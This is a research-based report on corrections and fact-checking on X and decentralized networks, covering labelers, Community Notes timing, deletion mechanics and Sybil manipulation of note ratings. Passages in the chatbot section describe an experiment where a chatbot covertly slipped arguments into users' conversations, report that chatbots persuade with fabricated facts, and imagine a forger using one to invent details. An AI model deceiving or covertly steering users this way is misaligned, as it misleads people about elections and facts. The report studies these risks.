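P(false | no label) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If one claim in ten is false and a labeler catches 90% of the false ones, an unlabeled claim has only a 1.1% chance of being false. If the labeler catches 5%, the chance is 9.5%, almost the same as the 10% without a labeler. A volunteer service on Bluesky will usually be more like the second labeler. The danger is that subscribers will mistake it for the first, since they have little way of knowing how many falsehoods it missed.

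A labeler can reduce this problem by also marking true claims, and the Olympics experiment suggests that doing so is worthwhile in itself. Wack and colleagues found that fact-checks confirming true statements improved people's judgments of them by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, and that the gains persisted after the Games. People have plenty of room to improve at recognizing true news. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which they were worse at it than at recognizing false news.

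*Fact-check?* points out that Community Notes contributors on X can write that a post is not misleading, but X never displays that verdict to readers. An open network that copied Community Notes would have the same limitation unless it changed the rules. An AT Protocol labeler can define a "confirmed" label at any time, and a signed camera record gives narrower reassurance about a picture's origin.

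### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit to that person the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) by telling Americans about real political scandals. Politicians who dismissed the story as misinformation kept more support when participants had read about the scandal, but not when participants had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before today's video generators existed, so such denials may work better against video now.

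A false warning from somebody else can have a similar effect. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly told people that the real bribery video was a deepfake, the share who judged Carter guilty based on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the influencer experiment, the difference was much smaller and not statistically significant. If a corrupt official persuaded a popular labeler to put an "AI-made" label on the poll worker's genuine photo of officials turning voters away, some of the labeler's subscribers would probably stop believing her. People using a different labeler would see the photo without that label, which is an argument for having several labelers.

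General warnings are riskier because they cast doubt on real content too. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched five videos after being told that at least one was a deepfake. Just 21.6% flagged only the one fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general warning made people less certain that Carter was guilty even when the video was real, but no more likely to say it was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether.

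Even ordinary fact-checks can make people doubt true claims. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy advice and news coverage of misinformation in the United States and Poland. In the American sample, one style of fact-check reduced belief in false statements by 0.35 on their measure and belief in true ones by 0.11. This does more good than harm if a reader meets true and false claims equally often, but more harm than good if she meets ten true claims for every false one and the doubt spreads to all of them.

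### Warnings before the falsehood

Another approach, "prebunking", prepares people before a falsehood reaches them. It warns them about a misleading technique or shows them a weakened example of it, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a harmless form of a disease. According to the review in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, prebunking games and messages build resistance that lasts for weeks, and they work in several cultures.

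According to the same review, an hour of in-person media literacy training in India did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation. Media literacy warnings also had almost no effect in the study of political deepfakes that PsyPost describes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) says that prebunking requires someone to anticipate the manipulation and often fails to carry over to other kinds of falsehood.

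Elections are well suited to advance warnings because the same lies recur. An election office could predict that somebody will claim a polling station has closed, and could tell voters the day before where to check. On an open network, it could do this from an account under its own domain name, without a labeler or a pool of raters. A vague warning that the feed will be full of AI fakes would be worse than none, since it would also make people doubt a voter's real photo of the undamaged polling station.

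### Who delivers the correction

The American Psychological Association's statement reports that corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user, and whether their tone was polite or rude. Gallegos and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between arguments attributed to a human expert and those attributed to an AI.

A stranger's comment may still have little effect on belief. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes an experiment that tested fact-checking comments under false posts about COVID-19. The comments reduced belief by 6 to 7% in Brazil and by up to 10% in India, but made little difference in Britain, where few participants had believed the posts to begin with. Replies are the one form of correction that every open network already has, so these results are a useful baseline for more elaborate proposals.

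Crowd notes give reasons, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which readers trusted notes with context more than bare misinformation flags. The same review reports that anger in the replies rises by 13.2% once a note appears. Another study in the review found that notes work especially well against rumors people would like to be true, while related news articles work better against frightening ones. The rumor about the burning polling station is frightening for most voters, so a link to a local newspaper's report might work better than a note.

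Political identity can still make it matter who delivers a correction. Wack and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks from political opponents were more likely to backfire. Notes avoid some of this because their writers are anonymous. Web-of-trust filters instead show corrections only from people the reader already follows or trusts. Drew Margolin and colleagues (2018) found that Twitter users were more likely to accept a correction from someone they followed and who followed them back than from a stranger. They observed real conversations and didn't assign the messengers at random, so friends may have picked easier cases.

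Field trials on WhatsApp come closest to showing what a trusted source can do where the operator can't see the content. In *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (2020), Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and Shelley Liu worked with a civil society organization in Zimbabwe with 27,000 newsletter subscribers. The organization randomly chose which subscribers would get messages countering false claims about COVID-19 earlier than the others. Among 864 who answered a survey, the messages raised knowledge about the virus by 0.26 standard deviations. They also appeared to cut lockdown violations by 30 percentage points, although the researchers estimated this indirectly because few people would admit to breaking the rules.

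Bowles and colleagues later sent people in South Africa regular fact-checks over WhatsApp for six months. The participants became better at judging claims they hadn't seen before, especially if they received short texts instead of podcasts.

These trials support reader-chosen services and, to some extent, the shared services that could supply their material. Nobody had to find the false messages or attach anything to them. But the Zimbabweans had subscribed to an organization they trusted before the pandemic began, and most voters who see the burning polling station will have no such subscription.

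### Conversations with a chatbot

Unlike a label, a chatbot can answer the particular reasons a person gives for believing a falsehood. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the average for all kinds of intervention against such beliefs.

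The conversations don't seem to make people better at spotting falsehoods without the chatbot's help. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that participants gained no lasting skill. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot that detects real images in false contexts. Participants in three countries used the chatbot, then had to manage without it a week later. A chatbot in a Nostr or Bluesky client would therefore help readers mainly with the claims they asked it about.

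Velez and colleagues found in their own experiment that persuasion depends heavily on having a real conversation. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

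The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap is partly because 40% of the people targeted by the hidden campaign never came across the arguments, but the estimated effect on those who did was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The passages about basic income were typically 54 words long in a hidden conversation and 212 in the open one.

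The experiment was about opinions on a policy, so its numbers don't transfer directly to factual corrections. But it suggests that a chatbot in a client would correct few people if it waited for a chance to bring up a correction, and many more if readers asked it whether the polling station was really on fire. X's users already ask Grok such questions. On an open network, the developer of each client would decide whether to offer a chatbot and which one, and readers who distrusted it could switch clients.

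The same persuasive power can also lead people to believe falsehoods. In the open conversations, the chatbot moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents toward it by 0.22, so it could persuade people in either direction. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that six minutes with a chatbot moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, and that chatbots persuade with both real and fabricated facts.

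The forger who posted the photo of the burning school could therefore use a chatbot to answer every doubter with invented details about when the fire started and which roads the police have closed. A label or one-line note under the photo would not rebut those details, and the voter standing outside the school could hardly keep up with the replies.

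## Whether corrections arrive in time and reach those who saw the falsehood

In most of the experiments on belief, participants saw the correction within minutes of the falsehood. On a real network, somebody has to write the correction first, and by then most of the people who will ever see the post may have seen it. The best data on these delays come from X, which publishes the time of every note and of every change in a note's status.

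### How long a note takes

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Crowd* that the first note on a health post on X came a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and that raters then needed another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. They examined 30,791 English notes on 25,484 posts, up to August 2025. If the photo of the burning polling station, posted at 7:40 a.m., followed these medians, somebody would write the first note at about 6 p.m. and raters would reach a verdict after 1 a.m.

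| Step | Fastest quarter done within | Half done within | Three quarters done within | Nine in ten done within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the first note | 3.4 hours | 10.4 hours | 23.0 hours | 49.1 hours |
| Reaching a verdict on it | 3.6 hours | 7.2 hours | 18.4 hours | 76.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues put the median total at 17.6 hours, which is the sum of the two medians. The median of a total can differ from that sum, but studies of notes on all subjects give similar figures. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found that a post's first helpful note appeared after a median of 15.3 hours. The mean was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found a median of 18.1 hours.

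Reposts come much sooner than notes. Chuai and colleagues found that half of the reposts a typical post received in its first 36 hours came within about six hours. By then, X had displayed only 13.5% of the helpful notes.

AI writers have sped up the drafting of notes. One system, described by Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Better with Experience*, drafts a note on a health post in under two minutes on average. But the note still has to wait for human raters. *Fact-check?* followed posts that X users had asked the chatbot Grok about. The first note was typically written within half an hour of the first question, but the first displayed note came a median of 7.3 hours after that question.

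The wait may get longer if the raters can't keep up. Arora and colleagues report that the number of submitted notes rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

### How many posts get a note

In the health data, 87.9% of notes never left the status "Needs More Ratings". Across all subjects, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *Supernotes* that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. They also report that 12.5% of such posts did get a helpful note, which would leave 87.5%, so the 91% is approximate. The counts published by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues give 10.5% as the share of posts that displayed a note, and those of Chuai and colleagues, which cover only English posts, give 15%.

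Some of the remaining posts don't need a note. In Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data, at least one contributor said no note was needed on about 68% of posts, for instance because the post was an opinion. But these objections are a poor guide to which posts need notes, because X showed notes on 14% of the posts that drew them and only 5% of the others. The share of false posts that go uncorrected is therefore uncertain, though probably large.

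Notes can also disappear as more ratings come in, so a reader who returns to a post the next day may find no correction there. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) counted 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, and X later stopped displaying 30.2% of them.

### What a note does to sharing

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, estimate that reposts fall by 46.1% once a note appears on a post. They used 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 16.9% had a displayed note. They compared each post with a note to a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts without a note whose engagement had followed nearly the same course until the note appeared. They took the difference in engagement after that point as the note's effect.

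Chuai and colleagues estimated that displayed notes reduced reposting by 62.0%. They matched each noted post with a post that had similar content and a similar author but no displayed note, then compared how reposting changed. Suppose noted posts fall from 100 reposts an hour to 19, while the matched posts fall from 100 to 50 simply as they age. The effect is then 19/50 − 1, or −62%.

The periods studied probably explain part of the difference. Chuai and colleagues' data run from October 2022 to June 2024, and the effect grew from about 25% in the first two months to 70.5% after 21 months. Slaughter and colleagues' posts come from the early part of that period. The hours counted also matter. Chuai and colleagues' estimate covers hours 1 to 12 after the note appeared, during which the effect rose from 38.6% to 68.2%. Posts with similar authors and topics may also lose momentum at different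 rates, which a synthetic control handles more directly, but this is unlikely to account for much because Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups in the hours before the note.

Over a post's whole life, the two estimates are closer. Slaughter and colleagues found 11.6% fewer reposts in total, and Chuai and colleagues found 15.3% fewer over 36 hours. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, total reposts fell by 24.9% for the fastest notes and 0.1% for the slowest.

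The drop in reposts also overstates how many people a note protects, because a voter can believe the polling-station photo without sharing it. Slaughter and colleagues found that views fell by only 13.5% after a note appeared and by 5.5% in total. But people who see the post after the note appears also see the note.

A note also makes a post's author more likely to delete it. X's data didn't include the time of deletion, so Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with posts whose notes scored just below it. The odds of deletion were 103.4% higher above the threshold. Users deleted 9.8% of posts without a displayed note, so doubling the odds would raise the deletion rate to about 18%. Corrected users don't seem to become more careful afterward, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting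 by corrected users* (2026).

### How much sharing the notes prevent

Let c be the share of posts that get a displayed note, e the share of a post's engagement that comes before the note, and r the fall in engagement after it. The share of all engagement that notes prevent is then

P = c · (1 − e) · r

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that earlier studies found notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had occurred. If a note cuts the remaining engagement by 46%, it prevents 0.2 × 0.46, or about 9%, of the post's total engagement. If only 9% of posts get a note, notes prevent 0.09 × 0.092, or about 0.8%, of engagement across all posts.

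The two studies of reposts can be used to check the 80%. Dividing the total fall in reposts by the fall after the note gives about 0.25 in both studies (11.6/46.1 for Slaughter and colleagues, 15.3/62.0 for Chuai and colleagues), so roughly three quarters of reposts came before the note. With that figure, notes would prevent about 1% of all engagement instead of 0.8%.

The calculation treats reposts as a stand-in for all engagement, leaves out deletions, and assumes that notes would work equally well on every post. It also assumes that all posts get the same number of reposts, but in Chuai and colleagues' data, posts with a displayed note had a median of 432 reposts and the others had 258. If those medians were typical, the 9% of posts with displayed notes would account for 14% of reposts, and the total prevented would rise from 0.8% to 1.3%. But the formula covers only posts about which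 somebody wrote a note, so it leaves out fabrications that nobody challenged.

Chuai and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if every displayed note had appeared two hours after the post. Reposts would have fallen by 53.1% instead of 15.3%. The table combines these two figures with different levels of coverage, again for posts of equal size.

| Share of posts with a displayed note | Reposts prevented at the actual speed | Reposts prevented if notes appear after two hours |
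|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 15.3% | 53.1% |

Because so few posts get a note and the notes arrive so late, fixing only one of these problems would achieve little.

On an open network, the total also depends on how many readers use a client that displays notes. If one reader in ten did, and everything else were as on X, the 0.8% would shrink to about 0.08%. The effect on those readers could well be similar to the effect on X, since it presumably comes from people deciding not to share, but nobody has measured it. The value of e could be higher on Mastodon, where home feeds are chronological and old posts soon drop out of sight. These are inferences from the networks' designs.

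### Publishing by precedent

X could show more notes, and show them sooner, if it required fewer ratings. The core scoring model lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculated that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no support. A note with an average support of 0.5, after adjusting for its raters' generosity and viewpoints, therefore needs 36 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40. X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

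About a third of the undecided notes that passed the core model's other tests had enough support per rating and needed only more ratings, which many will never get. Among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

Laprevotte's alternative compares a new note with earlier decisions. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint axis: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far out on that side. The rule publishes a note if it passes these tests:

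1. It does at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X has rejected does at least as well as this one on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more rater on either side opposed it as strongly as possible.

Laprevotte tested a rule for publishing notes by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026 in the order they arrived. The rule would have published 75.4% of the notes that X published and 35,945 that X did not. Together, X and the rule would have published 39% more notes than X did. On notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean was higher because the rule avoided some of X's longest delays.

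To check quality, Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters found 85.8% of the added notes helpful, compared with 90.8% of all the notes X published. About a third of the added notes that the rule published early also lost enough support that they would have failed the rule's tests by the time X makes a note's status final, two weeks after it is written.

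The rule would improve coverage more than speed. X published 10.7% of the notes in the replay, and adding the rule would raise this to 14.9%. For the polling-station photo, a gain of 0.9 hours would move the median display time from about 11 p.m. to about 10 p.m., by which time the polls would normally have closed. A new system on Bluesky or Nostr would also have no precedents. It could borrow X's, but the eight numbers depend on how X's raters behave, and a smaller community with different divisions might need to build its own history first.

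### Replies within minutes

Replies disputing misleading posts on X appear far sooner than Community Notes. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, analyzed 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that later received notes. They trained a language model to recognize replies that dispute a post and give a reason or evidence. The median time to the first such reply was six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours until someone wrote the first note.

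For the polling-station photo, that would mean a correction at 7:46 a.m. But the classifier detects attempts at correction, which may themselves be wrong. It also classified only 91% of replies correctly in a small test, and these posts had about 1,200 replies each. Even a few false positives among the earliest replies would make the first correction seem earlier than it was.

An early objection is also weak evidence that a post is false. Among 100 comparison posts for which nobody had written or requested a note, 79% had an objecting reply within two hours. The number of such replies is more informative. By the time somebody would typically write a note, posts that later displayed one had a median of 15.5 objecting replies, against 4 for the comparison posts.

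A labeler on Bluesky could watch the firehose for posts that attract an unusual number of reasoned objections and send those to human fact-checkers first. This would be harder on Mastodon, where replies may not reach every server that holds the post. On Nostr, how well it worked would depend on which relays the labeler reads.

A forger can also interfere with corrections posted as replies. Bluesky lets authors decide who, if anyone, may reply to a post, and hide replies they dislike. They can't remove an independent labeler's label this way.

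Readers who don't want to search through replies can ask a chatbot. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that on 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, someone had asked Grok before the note became visible. Grok's answer appears as a reply, so it has the same limited reach as any other reply.

### Alerts to people who already engaged

None of these measures helps a person who saw the photo at 8 a.m. and never looked at it again. X therefore alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post if a note later appears on it.

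The alerts go to the people most likely to have spread the falsehood, but they miss nearly everyone who only saw it. If 80,000 people see the photo before it gets a note and 2% of them like, repost or reply to it, X would alert those 1,600 people but not the other 78,400. The 2% is only an illustration, but most viewers of any post don't interact with it.

An open network could copy this remedy fairly easily. On Bluesky, likes and reposts are public records, so a fact-checking service could collect them and contact each person without the company's help. On Nostr, it could do the same with the reactions stored on the relays it reads. On Mastodon, the author's home instance has the most complete list of reactions, and an outside service would see only part of it.

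Delivering the message is the harder problem. A stranger's account that mentioned 1,600 people in an hour would look like a spammer, and a forger could use the same method to send false corrections. Alerts would work better if the reader's client produced them, using only services the reader had chosen.

### When the author deletes or edits a post

An author who deletes a post on X removes it for everyone, but on an open network the author's server or client has to send a deletion request to every other holder of a copy.

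When an author deletes a post in ActivityPub, their instance sends a "Delete" message to the other instances known to be involved, such as those with followers of the author. According to the standard, a receiving server should remove its copy and may leave a "tombstone", a marker that something used to be there, but nothing in the protocol can enforce this. Mastodon removes the post by default. A copy may survive on an instance that was offline for too long, that obtained the post indirectly, or whose administrator has changed the software.

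When an author deletes a post on the AT Protocol, their personal data server removes the record from their repository and announces the removal in the firehose. Relays pass on the announcement, and an App View that follows the protocol drops the post from its index. On Bluesky, the post normally disappears within seconds. Anyone who has saved the firehose may still have the post, and a badly maintained App View could keep showing it.

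On Nostr, an author asks for posts to be deleted by publishing another signed event that lists them, which is called a deletion request in the specification. Relays should stop serving the posts but keep distributing the request indefinitely, because some clients will already have copies of the posts. Clients are supposed to check that the same key signed both the post and the request, since otherwise anyone could delete anyone else's posts. A relay that ignores the request, or never receives it, will keep serving the post.

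All of these messages depend on the author or the author's host, and the forger has no reason to send one. They are more useful to a voter who shared the photo in good faith and regrets it. But deleting the photo doesn't help people who have already seen it, and may harm them, because someone who returns to check will no longer find the replies that explained why it was fake.

An edit can work better, because Mastodon sends the new version of a post to other instances in an "Update" message and notifies people who had reposted it. If the voter added "This photo is fake and the school is open" to her post, everyone who had reposted it from a Mastodon instance that received the update would be alerted. X does something similar with notes, but on Mastodon only the author can trigger the alert.

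The AT Protocol also lets an author replace a record, but each App View may handle the new version differently. Likes and reposts contain a hash of the version they refer to, so software can detect that somebody reposted the earlier wording. An ordinary Nostr post can't be changed, because its identifier is a hash of its contents. To correct it, the author has to publish a second post, which the same people may not see.

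Corrections sometimes need withdrawing too. On the AT Protocol, a labeler that wrongly marked a genuine photo as fake can publish a negation, a new label that cancels the old one. Clients that reload the post will then stop showing the warning, but a reader who saw it earlier won't learn that it was a mistake.

### Why nobody knows who saw a post

To alert everyone who saw the photo, somebody would need a list of those people. None of the three protocols requires a client to make public who has read a post, and each operator sees only part of the traffic.

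On Mastodon, the author's instance can identify which other instances it sent the post to, but not which of their users saw it. Those instances usually keep their own copies of images, so the author's instance can't count image downloads either.

Bluesky's App View comes closest to having a full record of who saw a post, because most clients load their feeds from it. Its operator could log which posts it delivered to each account, but not whether the reader scrolled far enough to see them. The protocol also lets a client send a custom feed's operator a report of which posts appeared on the screen, if the operator accepts such reports. Both records omit people who use another App View.

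A Nostr relay receives requests for posts, but those requests may not identify the reader, and a client often asks several relays for the same posts. Adding up the relays' logs would count some readers many times and others not at all.

Many users would be glad that no list exists of who saw each post. A fact-checker could use such a list to send a correction to everyone who saw a fake photo, but the police could equally use it to find everyone who saw a banned politician's post.

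### A client that checks again

The reader's own client does know what it has displayed, so it could look for corrections later without any central list. What follows is an inference from the protocols' designs and does not describe an existing feature. The client could work like this:

1. It stores the address of every post it displays, along with the date, and deletes the entry after a week.
2. Every hour or so, it downloads all the new labels or notes from the services that the reader has chosen.
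3. It compares the two lists on the reader's device.
4. If they match, it shows a message such as "You saw this photo on Tuesday. It is AI-made, and the polling station was open."

Someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day would have only 2,100 addresses to store after a week, or about 200 kilobytes. Downloading a service's whole list also protects the reader's privacy, because the service never learns which posts she has seen. Such downloads would be practical for a fact-checker that publishes a few hundred labels a day, but less so for a labeler that marks every sexual image on the network.

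A client on the AT Protocol or Nostr can check for later corrections by requesting everything a given account has published since a certain time from a labeler or a relay. A Mastodon client has no comparable stream of labels. It could request the current version of each post from the home instance, which would reveal edits and deletions but not a third party's correction.

A label applies to one post, but the reader may have seen the same photo in another, so a labeler would have to find and mark the copies, including old ones. Arora and colleagues met the same difficulty when they matched X's notes to Bluesky posts. Some posts had appeared before raters on X found the note helpful, so a labeler would have to add the correction later. An ordinary client would then show it only to people who came across the post again, but a client that checked its own history could also tell those who had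 already scrolled past.

Such a client still can't deliver a correction until someone has made one. Bluesky's own moderators have taken a median of more than a week to apply labels that need human judgment, and by then an alert about the polling station would be useless to a voter. A late alert about the fabricated video that accuses a poll worker of fraud could still be worth sending, because her neighbors will keep meeting her long after election day.

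## Whether corrections can resist manipulation when accounts are free

A client that looks for later corrections will pass on a false correction as readily as a true one. The forger who faked the polling station fire could open a thousand accounts and use them to rate the election office's denial as unhelpful and approve a note that says the fire is real. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many by creating accounts. X makes this harder by requiring six months of activity and a verified phone number from anyone who rates notes, as Mohammadi and colleagues describe. On Nostr, a new account needs only a new key, and a laptop can generate thousands of keys a minute.

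### Why strangers can't prove that they are different people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur examined whether a network could detect duplicate identities without a trusted authority to vouch for its members. He assumed conditions that favor detection: every message reaches everybody, nobody can break the encryption, and each honest participant uses one identity. But participants know one another only through messages, so two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

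An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass such tests as ρ separate participants, so a puzzle easy enough for an old phone would let someone with a thousand times the phone's power open 1,000 accounts. If the tests don't all take place at once, one machine can pass them one after another and open any number of accounts.

Members could vouch for newcomers instead. But if the network accepts anyone whom q members vouch for, an attacker who gets q accounts inside can use them to vouch for any number of others. The Roska Bridge operators did this with Mastodon invitations, where q = 1.

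Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can rule out Sybil attacks only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone simultaneously, and more participants must vouch for each newcomer than there are attackers in the whole system. No large network meets these conditions, so software alone can't rule out a Sybil attack on one, though some attacks may still fail.

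The authority can be easy to overlook. Douceur's example is a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organizations that assign them. X's phone rule relies on phone companies, and Bluesky's domain usernames rely on registrars, which will sell one person as many domains as she can afford.

### What newcomers have to pay

Duplicate accounts would matter less if people lost something by abandoning a name with a bad reputation. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this with a game. In each round, players meet a random partner and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters get nothing. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

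If names were permanent, players could punish cheaters in the next round, and cooperation would last. When names are free, a player can cheat for 2 points, come back as a trusted newcomer and cheat again. Established players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly at first. A cheater who changes names then gets 2 points in one round and −1 in the next, for a total of 1, while an honest player gets 2 over the same two rounds.

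Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which players distrust newcomers. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when accounts are free.

X ignores a new rater's first ratings. On an open network, a similar restriction on newcomers would also affect the voter outside the undamaged school. If she opened an account that morning to say there is no fire, a scorer couldn't distinguish her account from the forger's new ones.

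Dues also deter only people who want to keep their reputation. A forger who needs his accounts only until the polls close doesn't care whether people trust them the next day. He can prepare them months ahead, or steal accounts whose owners have already paid their dues, as the hijackers did with Gilbert's.

### Verdicts that depend on who is asking

A reputation function scores each account based on who trusts whom. It is symmetric if swapping the accounts' names doesn't change the scores, and Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating extra accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarizes Cheng and Friedman's result that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, but some asymmetric ones are.

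Suppose an attacker copies the whole network, with a fake account for every real one and a fake link for every real link. A symmetric formula, which ignores names, must give the fake copy of the most respected fact-checker the same score as the original, because the pattern of links is identical in both halves.

An asymmetric function breaks the tie by starting from an account that somebody already trusts, such as the reader's own. The fake half then scores nothing unless a real person links to it. A trusted starting point is necessary but not always enough. *MeritRank* (2022) examines three types of reputation system that earlier researchers called Sybil-tolerant and finds all of them vulnerable. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) also proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's.

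Votes need a further safeguard because an attacker who can't raise his own score may still have 1,000 fake accounts that each score nearly as well as he does, which gives him 1,000 good votes. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that limits how many votes each trust link can carry. Links close to the person collecting the votes can carry many, but links farther out can carry only one each. If three honest people have linked to the attacker, his 1,000 accounts can deliver about three votes in total.

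The guarantee is probabilistic, and it weakens if one of those three people is close to the collector. In tests on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp still collected more than 90% of the honest votes.

SumUp assumes that links are hard to get because they require both people's consent and usually reflect an offline relationship. A follow on Bluesky or Nostr needs no consent and takes almost no effort, so a scorer would have to use something stronger, perhaps mutual follows that have lasted for years. Prost adds that defenses of this type can fail against attackers at the edge of a network.

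Personal scores also mean that two users can see different verdicts on the same note. Suppose Ana follows local reporters, and her neighbor Ben follows people who believe the election is rigged. From Ana's position, the note that says the school is open has 14 votes for it and 1 against, so her client shows it. From Ben's position, it has 2 for and 9 against, so his client hides it. No fake account influenced either result. Ben's client hides a correct note because it accurately reflects the mistaken opinion of the people he trusts.

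There would then be no common note for a journalist to quote or a critic to check. Bridging would also work less well, because it needs ratings from people Ben has no connection to. SumUp can produce a common verdict if everybody uses the same trusted vote collectors, but somebody has to choose them. A network with free accounts can have a shared verdict if its users accept a shared starting point. Otherwise, either each user gets a personal verdict or everyone shares one that fake accounts can distort.

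### Manufactured agreement on X

The theorem is about reputation scores, but bridging has a similar weakness because the model infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which can be insincere. One person could control accounts that appear to disagree, and their shared approval of a note would then count as agreement between opposing camps.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) calculated how often fewer than ten such ratings would raise a hidden note's score above the threshold of 0.40. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes. They used published data from January 2025, not the live system. The table gives their results both for accounts limited to the range of viewpoints that simulated accounts reached and for accounts occupying the wider range found among real raters.

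| Note's score beforehand | Could pass, narrower range | Could pass, wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from manipulation. The danger is greatest for a plausible note with mixed ratings, such as "Officials are investigating a fire at the school." Coordinated accounts could also push a good note below the threshold.

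The 10.7% overstates the risk on X because these figures apply only to the core model, and X has other defenses. X looks for groups of accounts that rate suspiciously alike. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that then score too low. It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint axis, although Selvam and colleagues concede that this adds little protection against accounts that pretend to disagree. A note that becomes visible also attracts more ratings from real contributors, who may vote it back down.

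Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs about $30, almost all of it for ten phone plans at $3 a month. The risk may be higher on an open network, because that cost nearly disappears where accounts need no phone number. X's search for suspicious groups of accounts also works best when an attacker reuses the same accounts on many notes, but an attacker with unlimited accounts could use each one only once.

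### Biased and hostile raters

Notes can also fail without any fake accounts. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They set each note's true helpfulness in advance so they could check the model's results against it.

When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the model missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When each note had about as many ratings as on X, the model missed 30 to 40% under favorable conditions, and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. When the notes themselves were highly partisan, almost 80% of those shown were not helpful enough to qualify. These errors occurred with sincere raters, so an open network with too few ratings would misjudge notes even if nobody attacked it.

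Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of all raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the model showed no helpful notes. A coordinated group that targeted only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress them all, and it barely affected the other side's notes. If honest raters were polarized or chose notes according to their politics, as little as 5% could be enough. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which X's real contributors showed similar bias, tending to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful.

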